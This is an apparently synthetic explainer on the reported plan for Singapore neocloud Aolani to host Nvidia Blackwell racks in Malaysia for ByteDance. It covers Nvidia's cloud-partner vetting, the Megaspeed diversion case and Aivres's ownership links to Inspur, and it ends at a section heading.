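# Aolani Cloud, Aivres and the supply chain behind ByteDance's Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia

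## The reported deal and the companies in it

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, develops its own artificial intelligence (AI) models and runs apps built on them. Both require very large numbers of specialized chips, which many AI developers buy from the American company Nvidia. US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. For most of 2026, however, cloud companies in other countries could buy those chips and rent out their computing power, and some of their customers were Chinese.

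On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan for Aolani Cloud, a young Singapore company, to install Nvidia chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. Aivres, a California company, would supply the machines. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the plan involved about 500 Nvidia systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Tanna and Christy's Reuters summary from the same day. Aolani was then operating with about $100 million worth of hardware, so the new machines would be worth at least 25 times as much as its existing hardware.

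All of this was still a plan in March. In the first version of its story, Reuters qualified the cost figure with "if the plan goes through" and said it could not immediately verify the Journal's report.

### The machines

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor that trains and runs most AI models. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia GPUs that includes the B200 and the B300, which belongs to a later version named Blackwell Ultra.

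The largest AI models do not fit on a single GPU, so many GPUs have to share the work and constantly exchange data. Nvidia therefore sells Blackwell chips in complete racks as well as in smaller servers. The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs so closely that they work as one machine. "GB" stands for Grace Blackwell, because each GB200 unit joins two B200 GPUs to one Grace, a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also designs.

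Reuters wrote only of "systems", which Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identifies as GB200 NVL72 racks. It is safest to treat this as the magazine's own inference, but the arithmetic supports it well. 500 racks of 72 GPUs hold exactly 36,000, while 500 of Nvidia's standard eight-GPU B200 servers would hold only 4,000. Goulart (2025), in *GMI Cloud to Open $500M AI Factory in Taiwan*, reported about the same ratio in another buyer's order, with 7,000 GPUs in 96 racks of the newer GB300 NVL72 type, which would hold 6,912 at 72 per rack.

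The exact fit may also mean that someone calculated the number of chips from the number of racks, or the other way round, in which case neither figure corroborates the other.

### The chain from Nvidia to ByteDance

Five parties or places stand between the chip design and the engineer who uses it:

1. Nvidia designs the GPUs and sells them. It also decides which cloud companies may receive them, including when another firm builds and delivers the finished machines.
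2. Aivres is a server maker, meaning a company that buys Nvidia parts, builds them into servers or racks and sells those to data center operators. Aolani buys its servers from Aivres, which has ties to the Chinese server group Inspur.
3. Aolani is a neocloud, a young cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs. It would own the racks, operate them and collect the rent.
4. A data center in Malaysia would house the racks and provide power, cooling and network connections. Neither Reuters nor Tom's Hardware named the building or its owner.
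5. ByteDance would pay for computing power and use it over a network. It would own none of the hardware.

The racks would stay in Malaysia, and only data would travel between them and ByteDance. Aolani told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Much of the legal argument about the deal depends on this distinction between owning the chips and using them.

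Aolani had already been leasing servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Those servers used H100 chips, from the generation before Blackwell. Neoclouds are an established part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia calls the firms it supplies "AI clouds" and describes their customers as enterprises, startups and nations that want new vendors and capacity in their own region.

### Why ByteDance wants computing power outside China

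An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer or country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for advanced chips and decides whether to grant licenses. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organizations that may not receive controlled US goods without a license.

ByteDance was not on the Entity List in March 2026, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, but it still could not buy Blackwell chips for use in China, because the restriction applies to the whole country. It also could not order the racks for its own building in Malaysia without a license. Since 2023, BIS has required one to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company operates. ByteDance could use the chips without receiving them by renting from a firm that had no Chinese parent.

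ByteDance had some prospect of buying a weaker Nvidia chip, the H200, from the same generation as the H100. In January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, The Decoder reported. The US government was also willing to license sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) mentions one condition, a requirement to check customers so that the chips do not reach China's military.

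Chinese regulators had also discouraged purchases, asking local firms in August 2025 to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips and later pushing them toward domestic processors, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Reuters. ByteDance and Tencent did eventually receive H200 chips, but Beijing told companies to keep most of them in Hong Kong, where power and building space are scarce, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. A company in this position has reason to look for capacity abroad even when Washington allows it to buy some chips.

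The Journal reported that the Malaysian cluster is meant for AI research and development outside China and for meeting growing demand for AI from ByteDance's customers worldwide. Both purposes are plausible given the company's business. About a quarter of its revenue comes from outside China, and it has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder. Its products include the chatbot Dola, the video creator Dreamina and the video-generation model Seedance. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz counted five ByteDance apps among the world's 50 most popular consumer AI apps. Digital Today reports that ByteDance offers more than ten AI apps in China and has been releasing versions of them overseas.

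It is harder to know whether the use would stay within those purposes. According to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, Chinese companies have trained models on rented servers in Southeast Asia by connecting to them from China over the internet. The article also cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that named Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training models in the region's data centers. "Outside China" therefore reliably describes where the chips would be, but it is a less reliable guide to where the engineers would work or where ByteDance would use the resulting models.

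Malaysia was also one of several places where ByteDance was looking for Nvidia chips. The Journal had earlier reported talks about more than 7,000 B200 chips at a data center in Indonesia. In Norway, ByteDance gained the use of over 2,000 B200 chips through the British neocloud Nscale, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The customer was a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The Malaysian plan was about five times the size of the Indonesian one and up to 18 times the size of the Norwegian one. The evidence for the Norwegian case is stronger, though, because company filings revealed the link.

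### Who vouches for which claim

For the Malaysian plan, the evidence is a mixture of company statements, anonymous sources and journalists' deductions. The table sorts the main claims accordingly.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 500 systems, roughly 36,000 B200 chips, a cost above $2.5 billion | People familiar with the matter, speaking to the Journal |
| Aivres as supplier, Aolani as owner and operator | The Journal's report, citing people familiar with the arrangements |
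| ByteDance's two purposes | The Journal's report; ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters |
| Initial payments already made | Tom's Hardware, which writes "reportedly" and names no source |
| Aolani's $100 million of hardware, its compliance with export rules, its customers' lack of any claim to the chips | Aolani spokesperson |
| Nvidia's review of every cloud partner before it receives products | Nvidia spokesperson |
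| The systems are GB200 NVL72 racks | Inference by Tom's Hardware, supported by the arithmetic |
| Aolani exists mainly to serve ByteDance, and the H100 lease was a trial run | Inference by Tom's Hardware |

Nvidia's spokesperson argued that the export rules deliberately allow clouds outside the controlled countries, and that winning their business brings money and jobs to the United States. The spokesperson also told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner. Both statements describe general policy and would apply equally to a partner with no Chinese customers. Aolani told Reuters that it complies with all applicable export controls and aims to serve multiple companies across Asia and the rest of the world. In these statements, neither company confirms or denies an order of 500 systems for ByteDance. Since both had an obvious chance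 to call the report false, their answers slightly support it, but they are much weaker evidence than a contract or a shipping record.

Some retellings also made the plan sound more settled than the Journal's sources had. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) said that ByteDance "has gained access" to Blackwell chips, although the reported deal was a plan to rent computing power and involved no purchase by ByteDance. The Decoder's headline also described the company as securing access. Tom's Hardware went further and said BIS was "on board", but quoted no BIS official and cited no license. Someone who read only these articles could easily conclude that the racks were running in March 2026 and that the US government had approved the deal, but the reporting supports neither conclusion.

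### Signs of delivery since March

Later evidence shows that Aolani obtained hardware of the right type, but not that ByteDance's 500 racks arrived. In July 2026, Rafay Systems' *Aolani and Rafay Collaborate* (2026) announced that the two companies were deploying Nvidia's DSX OS software on Aolani's GB200 NVL72 infrastructure. This makes it more likely that Tom's Hardware identified the machines correctly and suggests that Aolani had at least some racks of this type by the summer. The announcement does not name a site or customer, or give the number of racks.

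In a press release of 21 September, Aolani (2026) said it expected to deploy 22,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 GPUs already in place or on order, which would fill roughly 360 racks if all of them were in NVL72 racks. The actual number of racks is probably lower, because the total presumably includes Aolani's older H100 servers.

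Aolani's own figures therefore fall about 10,000 GPUs short of the reported cluster, even before subtracting the GPUs that serve other customers. Aolani (2026) announced the same month that it would also supply GPU capacity to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses. The gap may exist because the plan shrank, because part of the order was waiting for a later phase, or because Aolani counts only the GPUs covered by signed contracts.

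The new GPUs do not clearly close the gap. More than 10,000 of them are for the Philippines, according to YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner there, which leaves fewer than 12,000 for Malaysia. Adding these to the earlier 26,000 gives a Malaysian total of up to 38,000, close to the figure in the Journal. This total is weak evidence about ByteDance because it assumes that all the earlier GPUs are in Malaysia and combines different chip types and customers. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani had about 80 megawatts of capacity committed in Malaysia in 2026, but committed capacity may still be empty.

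No company in the chain has publicly confirmed that the racks reached Malaysia or that ByteDance is using them. Any racks that had not arrived by late November 2026 are now subject to a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and for those used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the limits on physical shipments by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

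Nvidia then told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

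## How Nvidia approves cloud companies and routes Blackwell systems to them

Nvidia could suspend shipments to Southeast Asia in November 2026 because server makers cannot build Blackwell racks without its chips. But in the reported deal, Aolani would buy its racks from Aivres, so Nvidia relies on its partner program and its own customer checks for leverage over the final buyer.

### From the chip to the delivered rack

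Nvidia first sells GPUs, or circuit boards with GPUs mounted on them, to companies that build complete machines. Nvidia recognizes two kinds of builder in its partner program. An original equipment manufacturer, or OEM, builds Nvidia products into machines it sells under its own brand. A system partner designs and manufactures machines containing Nvidia technology and may sell them to other partners, a description that fits contract manufacturers.

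The builder assembles and tests the racks. Some cloud companies order directly from a server maker, as Aolani does from Aivres. Others buy through a reseller, which may itself buy from a distributor. Each extra company in the chain adds another sale between Nvidia and the firm that runs the machines.

No public invoice or shipping document shows how Aivres supplied Aolani. The closest evidence comes from Aivres's sales to Megaspeed, another young Singapore cloud company with machines in Malaysia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces the trade record of a June 2024 shipment of $25.4 million worth of servers with Nvidia's H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The record lists Aivres as the exporter and Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, as the importer, and does not list Nvidia as a party.

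The table applies this pattern to the whole chain.

| Step | Who invoices whom | Who exports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells GPUs and boards | Nvidia invoices the server maker | Nobody, if the server maker takes delivery in the United States; otherwise the firm that sends the parts abroad |
| The server maker sells finished racks | The server maker invoices the cloud company | The server maker, as in Aivres's shipment to Speedmatrix |
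| A distributor or reseller steps in (some deals only) | The server maker invoices the intermediary, which invoices the next buyer | Whichever firm sends the racks abroad |
| The cloud company rents out computing power | The cloud company invoices its customer | Nobody ships any hardware |

Aivres was therefore probably the exporter of any racks that went to Aolani from the United States. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia must ensure that every shipment complies with BIS rules, but the exporter has to work out whether a shipment needs a license and apply for one. Trade databases could show no sales from Nvidia to Aolani even if all 500 racks had arrived, so a search for Aivres, or for whichever company imports on Aolani's behalf, would be more likely to find evidence of the shipments.

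The buyer's address may also not show where the goods went. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Singapore police were investigating the companies that bought them.

When Blackwell systems are scarce, Nvidia can influence who gets them first, because it decides how many chips each server maker receives and which cloud companies may have the finished machines. Aolani's partner status gives it priority access to the newest chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* makes a similar claim about Aolani's place in the supply line. Both claims are plausible, but Nvidia does not promise any partner a place in the queue in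 its descriptions of the program.

### The Nvidia Cloud Partner program

The Nvidia Partner Network is Nvidia's program for firms that build, sell, install or rent out its technology. An Nvidia Cloud Partner is a member whose main business is providing hosted software and services to customers. Nvidia's *Terms and Definitions*, a page of its technical documentation, defines the term more narrowly, as a partner that buys Nvidia's hardware reference architecture to build an AI data center, a definition that makes cloud partners primarily Nvidia's customers.

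Companies join the Nvidia Partner Network (NPN) by invitation and cannot apply, according to a reply posted on Nvidia's behalf in *How to Become an NPN Partner?*, a thread on its developer forum. Nvidia's contract terms for its AI products also allow it to require companies that offer those products as a cloud service to take part in the program.

The network has three membership levels, although some types of partner have only one:

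- Registered is the entry level. These partners invest in training and get access to product, sales and marketing tools.
- Preferred partners work toward goals for training and revenue, among other things, and receive more benefits.
- Elite partners have the closest relationship with Nvidia.

CoreWeave, an American neocloud, joined at the Preferred level and later announced that it was the first cloud company to reach Elite for computing. Revenue counts toward promotion, so a higher level partly reflects how much business a partner does.

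Nvidia also gives cloud partners a reference architecture, a blueprint for a data center that can run large AI models. Nvidia says it saves time and money and ensures that the hardware and software work together. Partners that build to this design can receive a separate title, Reference Platform Nvidia Cloud Partner, which is also by invitation. It is less clear how strictly an ordinary cloud partner must follow the blueprint.

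Other benefits help partners find customers. Nvidia publishes a list of its cloud partners, and startups in its support programs can request free credits to spend with them. Its Exemplar Cloud scheme uses Nvidia-backed benchmarks to check a cloud's performance. Nvidia can also become a customer itself. Its requirements for partners that supply it with GPU capacity, which Nvidia (2026) updated in September, cover the infrastructure and how the partner operates it.

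Tom's Hardware and Wccftech both called Aolani a "Tier-1 partner", but the phrase appears in none of these materials and is not one of the program's published levels. Tom's Hardware says it means certification by Nvidia and priority access to new chips. It might be a loose name for Elite status or a category that Nvidia's sales staff use privately. Anyone assessing a neocloud that describes itself this way should ask for its partner type and level in Nvidia's terms and check the answer against Nvidia's public list.

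### What the vetting covers

Nvidia says its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner that receives its products "directly or through an OEM". Under that policy, a cloud company such as Aolani cannot avoid Nvidia's review by buying from Aivres, and it is harder for Nvidia to disclaim responsibility for Aivres's customers.

The statement does not say what each team looks for, how many applicants fail or how often Nvidia repeats the review. An Nvidia spokesperson told the New York Times that field operations teams often host groups of customers at conferences, so at least one of the three teams that approve customers also looks after relationships with them.

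Partner status is reasonable evidence that a company has a real relationship with Nvidia and that Nvidia had no objection to it when it was admitted, but it reveals little about who owns the company. Nvidia's compliance staff do look into ownership, as the Megaspeed case shows, but their findings are not published in the program's levels and titles. An outsider has to check company registries in every country where a company in the ownership chain is registered.

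Cloud partner status also does not identify the final customer. As the program is described, a partner can rent its GPUs to many companies or to just one. Contracts and audited accounts are better evidence. Nscale's filings, for example, showed how much of its revenue came from ByteDance's subsidiary.

As Tom's Hardware points out in Aolani's case, partner status is not an export license. When Nvidia's spokesperson said that the company clears its partners, the spokesperson was describing Nvidia's private decision about whom to do business with, not official permission.

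### How Megaspeed passed

Like Aolani, Megaspeed was a young Singapore neocloud that bought from Aivres, kept machines in Malaysia and appeared to serve customers in China. Nvidia approved it in 2023, and enough has since become public about the company to check what Nvidia's review missed.

Megaspeed started as the Singapore operation of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include the Chinese central government. According to the New York Times, 7Road split off the operation in 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved the new company within four days and that Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

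Four days is very little time to examine a company's owners, money and customers. Nvidia may have started earlier, since the business already existed under another name. If so, Nvidia's staff had more time to notice the connection to 7Road.

In an interview on 2 December 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns during its approval. He said the review "did not find any red flags". AsiaOne reported the interview in *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

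#### Who owned and ran the company

Ownership mattered most, because Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company headquartered outside China owned all of Megaspeed and that there were no Chinese shareholders.

This may well have been correct on paper. Corporate documents showed that Megaspeed belonged to a shell company owned by a Singaporean named Tan. At the shell company's address, the New York Times found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, traced the address of a company owned by Tan to a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the company.

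It was also unclear who ran Megaspeed. Its corporate paperwork listed Alice Huang as managing director for only the first eight months, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes Huang as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. The ministry says Huang knowingly gave police inaccurate information to downplay this role. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as Huang had claimed. If the ministry is right, Nvidia misjudged who controlled one of its biggest customers in the region.

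#### When Nvidia stopped selling

Speedmatrix began receiving large shipments in June 2024. Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another $1 billion over the following nine, mostly from Aivres, according to trade records the New York Times examined. The source of the money is unclear. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives a total of more than $4.8 billion over two years, which presumably includes purchases the Times did not count.

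In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. This worried US officials, because a smuggler can show inspectors the hardware and then ship it elsewhere. Three people familiar with the inspection told the Times that officials then shared their concerns with Nvidia and with the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

It is uncertain whether Nvidia kept selling for months after a warning, as this account suggests. Singapore's government says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed in June 2025, and Teter told the committees that no one had raised a concern about diversion.

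The later dates are more certain. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June on Teter's orders, after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. Nvidia did not inform the US government. The refusal was a good reason to stop selling, but Nvidia had approved Megaspeed about two years earlier, and billions of dollars' worth of hardware had probably already shipped.

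In October 2025, when Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for about four months, an Nvidia spokesperson told the New York Times that staff had visited Megaspeed that week and found no evidence of diversion. The spokesperson described Megaspeed as "running a small commercial cloud". Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. A reassuring statement from Nvidia about a customer, or about cloud partners in general, therefore does not rule out serious doubts within Nvidia.

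The no-sell list also seems to have worked imperfectly. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cutoff, but trade records seen by the New York Times suggested that shipments of advanced chips had ended by late July of that year. Nvidia can refuse new orders, but server makers and resellers may already hold chips they bought earlier, which could explain some of the later imports.

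#### Investigations and denials

The US government confirmed on 16 November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. A week later BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List. In the rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). No charges or court filings were public as of 1 December, as Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes.

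Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and independently verify its compliance. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense relating to the suspected false declarations about servers, but they issued a stern warning over the inaccurate information. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Teter told the House committees that he did not know whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

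Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. No public evidence shows that the affair affected Megaspeed's approval or prolonged the sales, either of which would make it relevant to the vetting. Teter said he informed Jensen Huang of the no-sell decision "right away", which suggests that Nvidia's lawyers could cut off a large customer without asking the chief executive first.

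### A partner inside China

The case of Sharetronic Data Technology shows even more clearly that Nvidia partner status does not give a company the right to receive restricted chips. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out AI servers, founded a joint venture called Guangzhou Fcloud Technology in 2024 to build computing infrastructure in China. Nvidia soon made Fcloud a cloud partner, even though exporting Nvidia's best chips to China required a license.

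Bloomberg found tax authority records of invoices for servers that Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, the sale covered 276 servers from the American company Super Micro and 32 from Dell. The Super Micro model takes eight H100 or H200 chips. The Dell model can hold several types of processor, but US export controls covered all of them at the time. The servers were also unlikely to predate the controls, because Washington had restricted such chips before either company began shipping these models.

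The invoices are strong evidence that Sharetronic handled restricted servers, but they do not show who brought the servers into China or exactly which chips the servers contained. Sharetronic says all its equipment came through legal channels and that it has no business relationship with Super Micro. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales.

Nvidia replied that Fcloud would need approval from both governments before acquiring any H200 servers, and that customers may not provide controlled servers, support or service without US approval. So Nvidia does not regard partner status as permission to receive its chips. The status may still have had commercial value to Sharetronic, which announced large purchases after Fcloud became a partner. Sharetronic also applied for bank loans to pay for its expansion, in some cases with servers as collateral.

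### Warning signs a reviewer could have seen

Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags" and that it was hard to justify the risk of supplying it. Nvidia saw Megaspeed as a newcomer that would compete with American cloud companies. Judging between these views depends partly on when each warning sign became visible and whether it could have had an innocent explanation.

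| Sign | When a reviewer could have seen it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue | At approval in 2023 | New cloud companies usually start without any |
| Recent separation from a Chinese company with state owners | At approval in 2023 | A genuine sale does end Chinese ownership |
| Ownership through a shell company | From corporate documents | Many private owners use holding companies |
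| An importer whose registered address was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign | From the first shipments in 2024 | Some firms use a registered address only for paperwork |
| $1 billion of purchases in three months, with no clear source of funds | By autumn 2024 | A large customer may have paid in advance |
| Equipment still in boxes | At the September 2024 inspection | The building may not have been ready |
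| Refusal to admit Nvidia's inspectors | By June 2025 | Landlords or tenants may restrict access |

Most of these signs are weak individually, and several would also apply to honest neoclouds. Aolani, too, was only a few months old at the start of 2024. The combination at Megaspeed was much more worrying, especially the recent Chinese parent, the elusive owner and the unexplained billions. Nvidia could have asked for bank records and customer contracts before shipping on that scale, and would have learned more from them than from checking the shareholder register again.

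A single review at admission is not enough, because four of the seven signs in the table appeared only after Megaspeed had started buying. Nvidia and Aivres could see the sudden rise in orders in their own sales, whereas an outsider would have needed trade records.

### What Nvidia has changed

Nvidia began to tighten its checks before Megaspeed became a public crisis in November 2026. It drew up an approved list that cut the number of authorized customers in Asia by more than half, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Its staff reportedly visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the companies that would use the chips. These steps go further than checking corporate ownership because they examine whether the business is real and who its customers are. The report relies on unnamed sources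 and does not identify the companies that lost approval. Aolani was evidently still in good standing in September, when it reached an agreement with Nvidia.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the location and identity of GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery and will create a team to test the national security risk of its products, services and customers. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If Nvidia enforces this, partner status will provide some evidence of a company's conduct after delivery,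 which it did not when Megaspeed joined.

Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. All three will report to the chief executive (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). This gives compliance staff more direct access to top management but does less to make them independent of it. A reporting line to the board would have been a stronger safeguard after the Megaspeed affair.

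The server maker remains a possible weak point under the new checks, because Nvidia depends on it to deliver the racks only to the cloud company that Nvidia vetted. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, and one pleaded guilty in October. When the House committees asked about the case, Teter praised Super Micro and said, "I don't know what that case has to do with Nvidia."

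## Aivres, the server maker, and its ties to Inspur

Aivres Systems, the California company that would build Aolani's racks, grew out of the American business of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The US government has restricted sales of American technology to Inspur since 2023 but has not placed the same restrictions on Aivres, which still builds servers with Nvidia's newest chips. Assessing the Malaysian deal requires knowing how closely the two companies are still connected and whether the connection matters legally.

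### How Inspur's American business became Aivres

In March 2023 BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List over its alleged work for the Chinese military. PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the alleged work involved supercomputing projects.

Soon afterwards, Inspur's Silicon Valley office changed the name on its sign to Aivres. The New York Times reported this in September 2026, according to a summary of its investigation by Taiwan's 自由財經, *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026). The Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror adds in its own summary that the business kept the same offices and workforce.

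Inspur's filings also show that its American unit changed its name but kept the same owner. The news site Asia Times compared several reports from Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's server business, which is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. In an early filing, Inspur Electronic called the unit Inspur Systems. In its interim report of August 2023, it called the unit Aivres Systems Inc. and described it as wholly owned.

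The new name had no direct legal effect. The Entity List covered only the companies named on it, so Inspur Systems could have kept buying chips under its old name. But banks, shippers and customers often check business partners' names against the list, and "Aivres" would not produce a match as "Inspur" would. A company doing entirely legal business might also want to avoid such matches, so the change is weak evidence that the company intended to evade the rules.

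Inspur Electronic's annual report for 2023, published in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres and did not mention any American operations, according to Asia Times. Inspur may have wanted to make the connection less visible, because four months earlier the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had urged BIS to trace the ownership of sanctioned companies. It may instead have sold or reorganized the unit.

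In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added six subsidiaries of Inspur Group to the Entity List, but not Aivres. Aivres was probably left off because it is an American company, not because BIS had cleared it. US export control law authorizes a list of "foreign persons", according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and Aivres is a California corporation. BIS has other ways to stop an American exporter, such as suspending its right to export, but there is no public sign that it has suspended Aivres's.

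Aivres's relationship with Nvidia continued through both rounds of listings. In May 2026 Nvidia named Aivres as one of more than 20 companies starting full production of servers for its next generation of AI technology, 自由財經 reports. In November Nvidia still described Aivres as an Elite partner for computing. Aivres also sells AI servers based on technology from AMD, Nvidia's American rival.

### Who owns Aivres

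Press reports differ on Inspur's stake in Aivres. PC Gamer writes that Inspur owns one third of Aivres's parent company. Asia Times writes that Inspur held a 33% stake in Aivres itself. Both attribute their version to a Wall Street Journal investigation of November 2025.

The interim report of August 2023 explains how both could be right. If Inspur Electronic owns all of Aivres and Inspur Group owns about a third of Inspur Electronic, the group's indirect share of Aivres is:

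100% × 33% = 33%

The "33% stake" is therefore probably shorthand for a two-step chain, and it is misleading about who controls Aivres. The owners of the other 67% can outvote an investor with a direct 33% stake. In the two-step chain, however, Inspur Electronic can appoint the whole board of Aivres, and Inspur Group's third of Inspur Electronic may be enough to control that company if the other shareholders are small and scattered.

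This calculation relies on a document from 2023, and the later evidence is thinner and less consistent.

| Date | Basis | Ownership of Aivres |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Inspur Electronic's interim report, cited by Asia Times | Inspur Electronic owns all of it |
| April 2024 | Inspur Electronic's annual report, cited by Asia Times | No mention |
| November 2025 | Wall Street Journal, summarized by PC Gamer | A parent company in which Inspur holds one third |
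| September 2026 | A columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, quoted by Asia Times | A sister company of Inspur Electronic |
| September 2026 | Unnamed Chinese commentators, mentioned by Asia Times | China Greatwall Technology Group owns all of it |
| November 2026 | CBS News | Chinese-owned, with Inspur as the parent |

The Eastmoney columnist wanted to reassure Inspur Electronic's shareholders that sanctions on Aivres would not hurt them. But if the columnist is right that the two are sister companies, they have the same parent, and Inspur Group may hold Aivres without Inspur Electronic in between. The multiplication above would then no longer apply, and the group's share of Aivres could be anything up to 100%.

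China Greatwall belongs to China's central government and is not on the Entity List. If it had taken over Aivres, the link to Inspur would be weaker, but Aivres would have a Chinese state owner. The commentators cited no official announcement, so the claim deserves little weight.

The most recent investigation is CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, published on 25 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026) in *CBS Investigation*, CBS used dozens of corporate filings and court records and concluded that Chinese firms control both companies, one of which is Aivres. Faisal gives no percentage for Inspur's share. The finding is consistent with full ownership by Inspur Electronic and with the sister-company version, but it is harder to reconcile with a 33% minority stake alongside unknown investors. It therefore strengthens the case that Aivres is still under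 Chinese control, but doesn't settle which Chinese company holds the shares.

Aivres does not publish its ownership structure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. California's routine company filings name a corporation's directors and officers but not its shareholders. A lender or a large customer can demand the shareholder register as a condition of doing business. Other outsiders have to look for Aivres among the subsidiaries and related parties listed in Inspur Electronic's later annual reports.

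### The 50% affiliates rule

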